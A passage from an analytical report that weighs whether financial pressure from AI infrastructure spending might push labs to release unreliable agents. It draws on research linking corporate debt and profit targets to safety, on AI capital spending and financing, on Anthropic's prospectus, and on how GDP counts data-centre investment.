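They think safety is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. A company that is short of money may turn down even profitable safety spending to conserve cash. Their example is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. Federal investigators partly blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve. BP was making very large profits at the time, so the case shows that managers can underfund safety even when the company has plenty of money.

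Cohn and Wardlaw list several other reasons debt and injuries could be linked. Heavy machinery is dangerous and also makes good security for a loan. Poor managers may both lose money and neglect safety. A fast-growing company may run short of cash while its new and overworked staff have more accidents. This last possibility matters most for AI developers because they are growing very quickly. The controls reduce these problems but do not remove them. Cash in the bank and cash flow, the two more direct measures of available money, were also no longer related to injuries once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They write that the debt result "should not be interpreted as strong evidence of a causal link".

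### A tax holiday as an experiment

To show that financial strain causes injuries, a researcher would ideally give money at random to one of two identical companies and count injuries at both. A 2004 tax law unintentionally came fairly close to this experiment. American companies normally paid up to 35% tax on foreign profits when they brought them home. The law let them do so once at 5.25%, and they brought back $312 billion. Companies with foreign profits received a windfall that had nothing to do with the safety of their American factories, while companies without foreign profits got nothing.

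Cohn and Wardlaw paired similar workplaces from the two groups and compared their injury rates in 2002–03 with those in 2005–06. Suppose, with invented figures, that injuries fell from 25 to 23 per million hours worked where the parent company had a windfall, and from 25 to 23.6 where it did not. The second group improved by 1.4 without a windfall, perhaps because equipment got better everywhere. The first group improved by 0.6 more, and that difference is the estimated effect of the money. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

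The real estimate was also 0.6 injuries per million hours, against an average of 24.7, so the windfall seems to have cut injuries by about 2.4%. Cohn and Wardlaw report 8.7% because they scale the effect up to a typical swing in a company's cash flow, and they calculate that the windfall was only 28% of that. This assumes the effect grows in proportion to the money.

The method works only if injury rates in the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. The rates had moved almost identically before 2004, which supports this assumption. When Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces only within the same industry, the estimate stayed at 0.6 but was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero in one of their two models.

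They ran the same kind of test on two other shocks. When oil prices rose, oil companies had more to spend on their other businesses, and injuries there fell by 8.4% for a typical swing in cash flow. That sample covered only 150 workplaces at 19 companies. When lending froze in 2007 and 2008, companies with a lot of debt about to fall due could not easily replace it, and their injuries rose by 11.9% on the same scale. Of the three shocks, the lending freeze is most like the situation of an AI lab that owes large payments on a fixed date. It is also the weakest test, because the two groups worked in different industries and their injury rates had already been diverging. Even so, a hidden difference between the groups could explain all the results only if it mimicked the effect of money in three unrelated events.

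### Recalls and lenders

Workplace injuries harm a company's own staff, whereas the claim about AI agents mostly concerns customers. In *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product and had more frequent and more severe recalls. The pattern held when they used two sudden falls in an industry's cash flow, which individual companies had not caused, to separate the effect of a company's finances from that of its management.

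Recalls are an awkward measure of safety because they happen only when somebody discovers a fault and the company or a regulator acts on it. A strained company that hid its faults would therefore look safer than it was. In a review of recall research, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) also point out that parties other than the company can cause a recall. They intended the review as groundwork for a meta-analysis, which would pool the results of many studies into one estimate. For now, readers have to weigh studies that use different measures and examine different kinds of strain.

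The studies do not all agree. Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found in 2003 that American companies with more debt committed fewer violations of workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, that the study did not compare each company with itself over time, and that a company can economise in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule. Debt could still plausibly improve safety. Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that debt disciplines managers, and a company fighting for survival may run its operations more tightly and so more safely. In the airline industry, according to Cohn and Wardlaw's summary, Georges Dionne and colleagues found some sign that debt affected accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than they owned. The theory of limited liability predicts trouble in that situation, because the owners have nothing left to lose.

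Lenders can add to the pressure. A loan agreement usually contains covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a certain multiple of earnings. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can demand early repayment or new terms. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) presents evidence that injuries rise after such a breach, as creditors push the company to cut costs. Earlier researchers had mostly praised creditors for improving how companies are run. In Jensen and Meckling's account, lenders write conditions into a loan to stop owners from gambling, but a lender who wants to be repaid next year may still prefer a smaller safety budget.

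### Profit targets and price booms

A shortage of money may matter less to safety than a profit target just within reach. Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found that companies that just met or slightly beat stock analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than companies that beat them comfortably or missed them, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog. A company about to miss by a little can close the gap by skipping some training or maintenance, but a company about to miss by a lot gains nothing from doing so.

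Peter Madsen found a similar pattern in 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU, his university, airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. This seems to conflict with Rose's finding that the least profitable airlines had the most accidents. But the two studies cover different periods and groups of airlines, and they judge profits differently, since an airline can miss its own goal and still earn more than its competitors. If Madsen is right, an AI company would be most tempted to hurry when one launch could bring it up to its quarterly target, and a heavily indebted company with no hope of meeting its forecast might hurry less. Madsen doubts that anyone consciously decides to trade safety for a target.

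Companies with plenty of money can also have reason to hurry. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied American metal mines, whose income depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially. An hour spent on a safety check loses more revenue when the ore is worth more. Events that gave mines extra cash without making production more valuable reduced injuries.

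Charles and colleagues separate two pressures that usually come together, lack of money and the wish to sell while prices are high. Both harmed safety, but the second generally did more harm. Dean Ball describes a similar pressure when he argues that labs have only a few months to earn back a model's cost. A company with no debts and a very popular agent would feel this pressure strongly, so a hurried release during a boom is not in itself a sign of financial strain.

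### Nuclear plants sold to profit-seeking owners

The best-known evidence against the claim comes from nuclear power, where many people expected the profit motive to be dangerous. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, as American states opened electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies whose revenue depended on market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares the sold reactors with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales.

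Safety at the sold plants did not get worse and may have improved. Hausman reports that they had fewer malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure for workers. The individual estimates are uncertain because such events are rare. Over the same period, the plants produced considerably more electricity, an increase that Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram put at 10 percentage points.

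Hausman's explanation is that a nuclear plant is cheap to run once built, so each day of closure loses a lot of money. Owners selling at market prices bore that loss themselves, which gave them a strong reason to avoid accidents that would close the plant. Utilities under price regulation could pass many costs on to customers, so they had less to lose from a closure. If she is right, a large investment can make an owner more careful.

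Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated part of the analysis. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and method, they found a much smaller improvement in emergency shutdowns, and no reliable improvement when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded in *Comment*. The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither found that the sales made it worse, which is a serious problem for the view that the profit motive always erodes safety.

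Hausman's result depends on the assumption that plants with fewer small events were also less likely to have a large one, because nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. That assumption can fail, since the hole in Davis-Besse's reactor head grew for years without causing an emergency shutdown. Her explanation also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, because without one an owner would lose much less money by neglecting safety. She warns that an owner who expects to close a plant soon might skip repairs.

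The number of reported events depends on outside monitoring. Bizet (2017) found that when local groups monitored French nuclear stations more closely, managers followed the rules for reporting events more faithfully but took no more care over safety. A researcher who saw only the number of reports could have concluded that those plants were becoming more dangerous.

### Regulators working to a deadline

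The claim about governments needs evidence on officials as well as companies. The best statistical parallel is the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. It later shortened the target for ordinary applications to 10 months and kept the 6-month target for urgent ones. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Critics said from the start that the fees would make the agency depend on the companies it regulated.

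Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes how Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined approval times for every drug with a new active ingredient that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, looking for changes after the FDA's deadlines took effect. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that many drugs were now approved just before the deadline. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008), he said these drugs were two to three times more likely than others to be withdrawn over safety, and two to seven times more likely to need an added "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest.

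*Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*, an article in the drug industry trade publication Pink Sheet, reported that the FDA was preparing a rebuttal, and agency officials later challenged the study's data. Companies withdraw very few drugs for safety reasons, so if the researchers had the wrong date or outcome for a handful of them, the ratios could change a good deal. The direction of the finding therefore deserves more trust than its size.

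Reviewers may have rushed their work in the last weeks before the deadline, or the drugs still under review by then may have been hard cases that would have caused more trouble whenever the FDA approved them. Both could be true, since a deadline does the most damage when the evidence is unclear and a reviewer would like more time. The study also leaves out the benefit to patients of getting good drugs sooner.

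Reactor licensing gives some support. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) compares American reactors by how long the government took to review their operating licences. Those with longer reviews later reported fewer safety events. Officials would presumably spend longest on the plants that worried them most, which should have produced the opposite pattern. But objections from states also lengthened reviews, and those states may have kept watching the plants closely afterwards, which could explain the result.

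Regulators can run short of experience as well as time. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that the government tends to send its less experienced nuclear inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. Doubling an inspector's experience raised a plant's score for emergency training by only 0.3 percentage points, but the paper estimates that this would save the industry about $1.2 billion a year in lost revenue.

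None of the officials in these cases hurried out of fear for an industry's investments. Congress had set the FDA's timetable to get medicines to patients sooner. The drug study shows what harm a shorter review can do, but not why a government might choose one.

### What carries over to AI agents

These researchers measured debt, cash and profit rather than sunk cost. Rose's operating margin comes closest because it includes depreciation, the yearly accounting charge for aircraft an airline has already bought, but she could not separate depreciation from fuel and wages. To test the claim as people usually state it, a researcher would need to compare companies with the same debt and cash but very different past spending. A company that paid for its data centres out of advertising profits would count as financially healthy in all of these studies, however much it had spent.

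The evidence therefore bears mainly on developers that depend on outside money, particularly as Rose found no clear effect among the largest airlines.

The effects on accidents and injuries were modest, mostly between 5% and 12% for a typical change in a company's finances. A 10% increase would take an agent from 10 serious errors in 10,000 tasks to 11, and nobody outside the company would notice. Releasing an agent is also an all-or-nothing decision, whereas a manager can trim a maintenance budget by 5%. Mild pressure might therefore have no effect at one company but change the decision at another.

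The studies were possible because American employers must keep injury logs, airlines cannot hide crashes, and reactor owners must report emergency shutdowns. Researchers have no comparable count of AI agents' errors across all customers and no reliable figure for how much work the agents do, so they cannot calculate a reliable error rate. Developers under financial strain may also be the least willing to publish their failures.

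Most of these industries also had regulators with the power to inspect and punish. The reactors Hausman studied stayed safe under owners who wanted profit partly because the NRC could shut them down, at great cost to the owner. An AI company's money troubles would be more dangerous in a country where no official could shut down an agent.

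## AI spending against AI revenue

AI companies' likely cash shortfall depends on how soon their chips must earn back their cost and who has to pay if the chips don't.

### What a $100 chip has to earn

Accountants spread the price of a chip over the years they expect the company to use it, and call each year's share depreciation. A chip that costs $100 and lasts five years therefore adds $20 a year to the company's reported costs. Earning $20 a year from the chip would not make the purchase worthwhile, because the lenders and shareholders who put up the $100 also want a yearly return for waiting, called the company's cost of capital.

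Suppose that it is 10%. A dollar that arrives in one year is then worth 1 ÷ 1.1, or 91 cents, today, and a dollar that arrives in five years is worth 62 cents. The sum of future income after shrinking it in this way is the discounted cash flow, which Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, uses to estimate what an asset is worth. The chip pays for itself if it earns a yearly amount *x* such that

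*x*/1.1 + *x*/1.1² + *x*/1.1³ + *x*/1.1⁴ + *x*/1.1⁵ = 100.

That makes *x* $26.38, which the owner must have left after paying for electricity, staff and taxes. This amount changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | What the $100 chip must earn each year |
|---|---|
| Five-year life, 10% cost of capital | $26.38 |
| Six-year life | $22.96 |
| Three-year life | $40.21 |
| Five-year life, 15% cost of capital | $29.83 |
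| Five-year life, 10%, but no income in the first year | $34.70 in each of the other four |

A chip ages whether or not anyone uses it, so a year without income raises what it must earn in each remaining year by almost a third. If every $100 of chips must earn $26.38 a year, a month idle loses about $2.20. A company with $10 billion of such chips would lose about $220 million a month while it tested an agent, but only if it could find no other use for them.

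Companies choose how many years to assume their chips will last, and *The AI Industry Is Built on a Big Unproven Assumption* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that some accountants suspect they choose badly. If a chip lasts three years but the company spreads its cost over six, the company reports a yearly cost of about $17 for every $100 spent, instead of $33. Its profits look higher until it has to write off the rest, so the pressure on managers may be weak for a few years and then increase suddenly.

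### A trillion-dollar gap

In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, the Stanford economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026) apply this kind of calculation to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. They estimate that the six companies have invested about $1.2 trillion in AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion from it. To break even, the companies would need $2.4 trillion of revenue over the next six years. To earn as much on AI as they do on their existing businesses, they would need $3.8 trillion.

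The method starts with the spending and calculates the revenue needed to justify it, using each company's own cost of capital. Applying the $100 chip calculation, with a six-year life and a 10% cost of capital, to $1.2 trillion would give about $1.65 trillion. The method's break-even figure is higher at least partly because it is total revenue, which must also cover running costs and taxes.

The companies need much of the money soon, because they generally expect AI chips to earn revenue for only five or six years. Bernstein and Cummings calculate that next year's AI revenue would have to be between $520 billion and $850 billion, roughly three to four and a half times this year's. That implies the six companies are earning about $170 billion to $190 billion this year. Depreciation alone may be that large. If two-thirds of the $1.2 trillion bought chips that last five years, and the rest bought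 buildings and power equipment that last twenty, the yearly charge would be about $180 billion, before electricity or returns to investors. This is only a rough check because some of the chips are not yet running, but it suggests that the gap does not depend on unusual assumptions.

Some of the revenue is also circular. A company that owns part of an AI lab may invest money in the lab, which then spends it renting the company's computers. Bernstein and Cummings write that without these sales, the companies would need even more revenue from other customers.

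Their estimate could be wrong in either direction. Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, notes that it assumes no meaningful rise in the cost of capital, although interest rates are going up. A higher cost of capital would make the target harder to reach. On the other hand, companies can earn money from AI without recording it as AI revenue. Meta sells little AI directly, but better AI models have improved its advertising. Bernstein and Cummings acknowledge that the hyperscalers' other businesses make AI revenue harder to count.

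A shortfall would not put every company in danger. It would affect Alphabet mainly through its share price and investors' willingness to pay for the next round of building.

Much of the spending behind the larger gap that people discuss is not yet sunk. Bernstein and Cummings add up forecasts of the six companies' spending from 2026 to 2030 and get $5.7 trillion, which would require $13.1 trillion to $18.7 trillion of revenue over ten years. The lower figure is about as much as the companies earned from all their businesses in the past ten years. Most of the $5.7 trillion is still only planned, and a company that loses confidence in AI revenue can cut whatever it has not contracted for.

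### Other estimates

In October, Bernstein and Cummings compared their result with others collected by Callum Williams, a journalist at the Economist (*A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, 2026). By all of these estimates, companies will need between $2.4 trillion and $3.0 trillion of additional AI revenue a year by 2030, five or six times their current AI revenue. That multiple implies nearly $500 billion of AI revenue today, far more than the September article implies for the six hyperscalers, so the comparison seems to count sales more generously, yet the gap is still large.

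*AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* (Cooter, 2026) reports that two consulting firms reached similar conclusions. Gartner estimates that data centre owners must earn $8.5 trillion through 2030 to cover their announced spending, financing costs and expected returns, and it forecasts no more than $3.6 trillion. Bain expects yearly spending on AI infrastructure to reach as much as $1.5 trillion by 2031, which would require more than $6 trillion a year in sales of AI services. Bain's target is at least twice as high as those in the October comparison, so the result depends heavily on the year and on what the forecaster counts. The estimates of required revenue all start from the building plans that companies have announced, so they are less independent than they look and will all fall if the companies build less.

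Goldman Sachs is more hopeful. Peck reports that the bank also found the hyperscalers' AI revenue to be below what they need to break even, but expects them to earn a return eventually. Cummings similarly told Peck that he thinks trillions of dollars of profit will be available, but not on the timetable that the investment requires. The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing, which matters for the claim about firms because a company that will earn plenty in 2035 may still urgently need revenue in 2027, unless investors are willing to wait.

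### Larger than the railways

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that data centres cost $41 billion per gigawatt. He expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, which would cost about $7.5 trillion. Spending by then on projects that finish later would bring the total for 2025 to 2032 to $10.3 trillion. In an earlier draft, he compared AI with four American building booms by their average share of GDP.

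| Boom in the United States | Years | Average yearly share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centres (projected) | 2025–2032 | 3.6% |
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |

The AI figure is a projection, unlike the other figures, which are historical. His March draft put it at 2.8%, and new plans and estimates over the next six months raised it to 3.6%. Shortages of electricity or chips could prevent much of the planned construction.

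Research Affiliates, an investment firm, describes much of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure as "capital churn" because chips go out of date much faster than railway track, and spending to replace old equipment resembles a running cost. The pressure to earn revenue will therefore continue after the building boom ends.

Research Affiliates also argues that the spending may be rational even if it never makes a profit, because falling behind in AI could cost a hyperscaler more than overspending. If so, race pressure caused much of the investment, as Myers West also suggested, and investors who share this view will wait longer for revenue.

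### From profits to borrowed money

The five largest builders raised their capital expenditure from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and for years they could pay for it from the profits of their other businesses. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research, which analyses technology companies, expects Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than the cash their businesses will generate. His estimate may be low, since the four companies forecast more than $720 billion for 2026 alone.

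Bonds are the simplest way to fill the gap. Most of the hyperscalers' recent bonds run for more than five years, according to the BIS, an organisation that serves central banks, so the companies won't have to repay them soon. Investors still see a risk, and the price of insurance against a default has risen, especially for the companies with weaker credit ratings. In *Where Are They Now?* (2026), an article in the property investment magazine PREA Quarterly, an analyst who had worried about a lot of debt falling due at once now thinks that danger has receded, because the companies have found buyers for long bonds. He still worries that chips lose value faster than their leases run out.

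Leases let a company use a data centre that someone else has paid for. In a report cited by Van Nieuwerburgh, the rating agency Moody's put the hyperscalers' lease commitments at about $970 billion, of which $660 billion did not appear as debt on their balance sheets. Much of the money for the buildings comes from private credit, or loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. Morgan Stanley expects outside investors to supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion that the hyperscalers' extra computing will cost between 2025 and 2028, with about $800 billion coming from private credit.

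Meta's Hyperion data centre, which Van Nieuwerburgh describes, combines several of these methods. Meta sold 80% of the $30 billion project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. A special-purpose vehicle called Beignet then borrowed $27 billion, so debt paid for about 90% of the project. Meta will rent the whole site through five leases of four years each, starting in 2029. It can leave at the end of any lease, but if the site then sells for less than a guaranteed price, Meta must make up the difference.

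Meta will therefore have to pay either the rent or the guarantee, yet American accounting rules let it leave both off its balance sheet for now. This arrangement costs Meta more than borrowing directly. Beignet's debt has an interest rate of 6.58%, at least one percentage point higher, which adds over $5 billion in interest over the life of the bond. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts this because investors value it like a software company and might stop doing so if they saw a lot of debt on its balance sheet. A researcher who applied Cohn and Wardlaw's study of debt and injuries to AI companies, using reported debt, would miss much of what the companies owe.

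### Who would pay if Anthropic could not

AI labs owe money less directly, through other companies that borrow to build their infrastructure. In November 2025, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced plans for $50 billion of computing infrastructure while earning less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies took on to build it.

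| Who owes | To whom | For what | Who steps in after a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI XPV Platform, a special-purpose vehicle | Five years' rent on Google-designed chips | Broadcom, up to about $29 billion |
| AI XPV Platform | Funds managed by Apollo and Blackstone, and banks | $34.5 billion of debt that buys the chips | Lenders can have the chips sold |
| Anthropic | Fluidstack, a data centre operator | Space and services in five data centres | No guarantor named |
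| Fluidstack | The companies that own the data centres | Rent | Google, for part of the loss |
| The data centre owners | Funds and other lenders | About $15.2 billion of construction debt | Lenders hold the buildings as security |

Broadcom helps to make the chips and Google designs them, so both earn more if Anthropic gets its computers. Their guarantees make the debt cheaper. Lenders protected by Broadcom accept 5.75% interest on the largest portion, while unprotected lenders, who are repaid last, want 8.5%. Chip suppliers support other borrowers too. According to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*, Nvidia agreed in a $6.3 billion deal in 2025 to buy any data centre capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave failed to sell through early 2032.

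Suppliers that want to sell chips have taken on much of the risk through guarantees, so lenders have less reason to ask whether Anthropic's products work. Anthropic still owes its rent, however, and if its revenue fell, it would have to cover the payments before Broadcom or Google did. A default would probably shut it out of further borrowing, even if the suppliers bore the final loss.

Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to stop the largest labs' expansion soon. This is evidence against the most urgent form of the claim, that a lab must release an agent this month to stay in business.

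### Anthropic's accounts

The gap between spending and revenue looks much smaller at some labs than it did a year ago. Bernstein and Cummings calculate that in 2025 Anthropic lost $1.76 for each dollar of revenue and OpenAI lost $1.60, more than twice Uber's loss per dollar in 2016 and more than five times Amazon's in 1999. In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its operating loss was $693 million, or about four cents for each dollar of revenue.

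Headlines focused on Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the same half-year, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss. The charge took no cash out of the company, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion. Anthropic also reports an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion, which leaves out the shares it gives its staff, although these are a real cost to its other shareholders.

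Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), the company earned about 67 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and more than $2 by the second quarter of 2026. The number of customers paying more than $100,000 a year had risen from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900.

Run-rate revenue, which scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year, grew even faster. It was more than $47 billion in May, and Peck reports that it topped $65 billion in the second quarter. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) gives $81 billion, from a November filing. These figures overstate what the company has earned. Actual revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $46 billion annualized, and $17.0 billion in the third, or $68 billion annualized. If the run rate had reached $65 billion by the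 end of June, sales hardly grew over the summer before jumping again in the autumn. The November filing warned that growth may slow sharply.

Anthropic also returned to an operating loss in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It lost $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, mainly because it bought $5 billion of computing at short notice (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without that purchase, it would have made more than $4 billion if its revenue had stayed the same, but revenue would probably have been lower because customers were using the extra computers.

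Anthropic's future bills are much larger. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that a September draft of the prospectus listed $518 billion of computing that Anthropic largely cannot cancel. The October version listed $630 billion, and Tully calculates that Anthropic must pay 70% of that, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the computers. By November the total had reached $895.4 billion. For illustration, if Anthropic paid this evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year. That is four times its second-quarter rate of spending on computing and slightly more than its run-rate revenue in November.

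Anthropic can meet the early payments even if sales disappoint. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments at mid-year, and its share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together they would cover a little under a quarter of its commitments. The company needs rapid growth over several years, but it does not need any single product to succeed by a particular month.

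Nolan reports from the prospectus that Anthropic traced 5% to 7% of its revenue this year to customers it later found breaking its usage policies, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33.3 billion in revenue over nine months. A lab gives up some of this revenue if it checks its customers more strictly, and it has more reason to keep the money when it has payments falling due.

OpenAI is in a weaker position, judging by public figures. Its run-rate revenue had passed $25 billion by February, and its contracts with Oracle and Microsoft alone total $550 billion. Its revenue has presumably grown since, but no comparable filing shows how much of that growth it spends on computing.

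### Scarce chips

For much of 2026, AI companies had too few chips to meet demand, whereas the theory of idle capacity assumes they have more than their customers need. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an essay on the state of AI in the second quarter, attributes the shortage to agents. One request can keep an agent working for hours, and a software engineer with several agents may use more computing in a day than a casual chatbot user in a year. AI providers, especially Anthropic, tightened their usage limits or began charging by use. Rents for four-year-old chips, which had been falling, rose sharply.

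If a four-year-old chip still rents at a good price, a lifetime of five or six years looks more reasonable for depreciation than sceptical accountants feared. Rents for old chips have been rising, but they had fallen so far since 2023 that even a sharp rise may leave them well below where they began. The shortage could also end as new data centres open, and the oldest chips would then probably lose customers first.

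SpaceX's xAI did have idle computers, because its models had attracted too few customers to make full use of its huge data centre, Colossus 1. It rented the site to Anthropic, a competitor. A company with spare chips might in theory push a weak agent onto the market to use them, but in this case renting them out was easier.

Scarcity can make agents less reliable in another way. Second Thoughts reports that changes Anthropic made to save computing accidentally worsened its programming agent, Claude Code, on at least three occasions, once for more than a month. Customers had chosen the agent when it worked better, and testing before its original release could not have caught faults introduced later. The faults came from too much demand for Anthropic's computers, which is the opposite of the pressure described in the claim about sunk investment.

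### The falling price of a given ability

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This makes old abilities cheap to supply, and competition then lowers their price too.

Suppose the $100 chip earns its $26.38 a year by completing 1,000 tasks at about 2.6 cents each. A year later, better software lets it complete 13,000 tasks, and competitors have pushed the price down to 0.2 cents. The chip still earns $26.38 if customers want 13 times as many tasks. If they want only five times as many, revenue from these tasks falls by more than 60%, to about $10 for the average chip. Some of the fall in cost comes from newer chips, so the owner of an old one benefits less than this example suggests.

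So far demand has grown fast enough to keep chips busy, and many customers pay for better models rather than buying older abilities for less. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, quoted in the Second Thoughts essay, argues that next year's best model will cost more than this year's, although today's abilities will become cheap. A lab can therefore keep its prices up only by keeping its models close to the best available. If it falls behind, it has to sell abilities that its competitors offer for a thirteenth of the price or less.

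Falling prices help explain why the payback window that Dean Ball described is so short. They put pressure on every lab, even those without debt. The pressure is greater on a lab with fixed payments, because it has promised to pay for its computers at today's prices while the price of what they produce keeps falling. Free models that anyone can run add to this pressure. Bernstein and Cummings note that AT&T and other large companies have moved more of their work to these models.

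### Whether buyers profit

Revenue can last only if customers get something for their money. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey that the consulting firm McKinsey published in August, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%, while AI labs were selling far more than the year before. Bernstein and Cummings add that companies seem unsure what they gain from expensive subscriptions, and that some have begun to cut back.

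AI may still be useful to the other companies in the survey. A company may save staff time without reducing its wage bill, or may pass the savings on to customers because its competitors have AI too. It may also have started too recently to notice an effect. Bernstein and Cummings note that electricity supplied 5% of mechanical power in 1900 and took another 30 years to reach 80%, and that factories gained most from it only after rearranging their floors. The rapid growth in Anthropic's large customers also suggests that many buyers see value in AI, even if their accounts don't show it.

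Unreliable agents may be one reason for the poor returns. If staff must check everything an agent does, the company pays for both the agent and the checking. A lab could then earn more by making its agents reliable than by releasing them sooner, since customers who profit are more likely to renew. But customers on yearly contracts will not leave at once, and a lab under pressure may care most about this quarter's new contracts. The 37% figure therefore gives labs a commercial reason both to improve reliability and to sell before doubts spread.

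### From a motive to a release

A gap between AI spending and AI revenue gives managers a motive to release unreliable agents, but it is not evidence that any of them did, because a company's accounts do not record how long it tested an agent. Managers can also relieve the financial pressure in other ways, such as by selling shares, as Anthropic did.

If investment pressure decides release dates, then judging by the companies' accounts, OpenAI should have hurried its releases more than Alphabet. Anthropic should have hurried more in 2025, when it lost $1.76 for each dollar it earned, than in mid-2026, when it was close to breaking even and held $122 billion. If all three hurried about equally, or if Anthropic hurried most when it was richest, competition would explain the releases better.

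When a lab decides whether to release an unreliable agent, the availability of chips can matter more than the size of the gap between its AI spending and revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned about $2 for each dollar it spent on computing. Suppose it had a new agent that failed often, needed several attempts at each task and earned only $1.20 per dollar of computing. While all its chips were busy, each dollar of computing moved to the new agent would have brought in $1.20 but cost $2 in sales. Anthropic would have earned more by holding the agent back and serving its existing customers, even if it cared nothing for safety.

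The same lab would reach the opposite conclusion if it had idle chips that it could not rent out. It must pay for the computing either way, so even an agent that earned 20 cents would be worth selling, unless its failures cost more than that. Epoch AI expects lenders to have paid out about $24 billion of the debt for Anthropic's chips by the summer of 2027, as the machines arrive. If demand grows more slowly than the deliveries, Anthropic will have spare chips just as its payments rise, and its motive to sell a poor agent will be much stronger than in 2026.

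## How much the economy depends on the AI buildout

The claim about governments is based on the idea that growth, share prices and pensions depend on AI, so officials fear anything that might stop the spending. Commentators have attributed anywhere from a small fraction to nearly all of recent American growth to AI. They mostly use the same official data but count different things.

### How national accounts count a data centre

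GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians estimate it by adding up spending by households, businesses, government and foreign buyers, then subtracting imports, because some of that spending buys things made abroad.

Suppose a company spends $100 on a data centre, including $70 on imported chips and servers. Investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $70, so GDP rises by $30. Statisticians subtract the $70 because the investment figure includes it even though the goods were made abroad, not because imports make the country poorer.

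Now suppose that GDP grew by $200 in the same year. AI investment was equal to half of that growth, but after subtracting imports, AI's contribution was $30, or 15%. Some of the electricians and money would have gone to other projects without the data centre. If those projects had added $15 to GDP, the data centre added only the other $15, or 7.5% of growth. An official who fears a crash needs this last figure, because it comes closest to what the country would lose if the spending stopped. The loss would be larger if the spending stopped suddenly rather than gradually, since electricians need time to find other work.

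### Estimates of AI's share of growth

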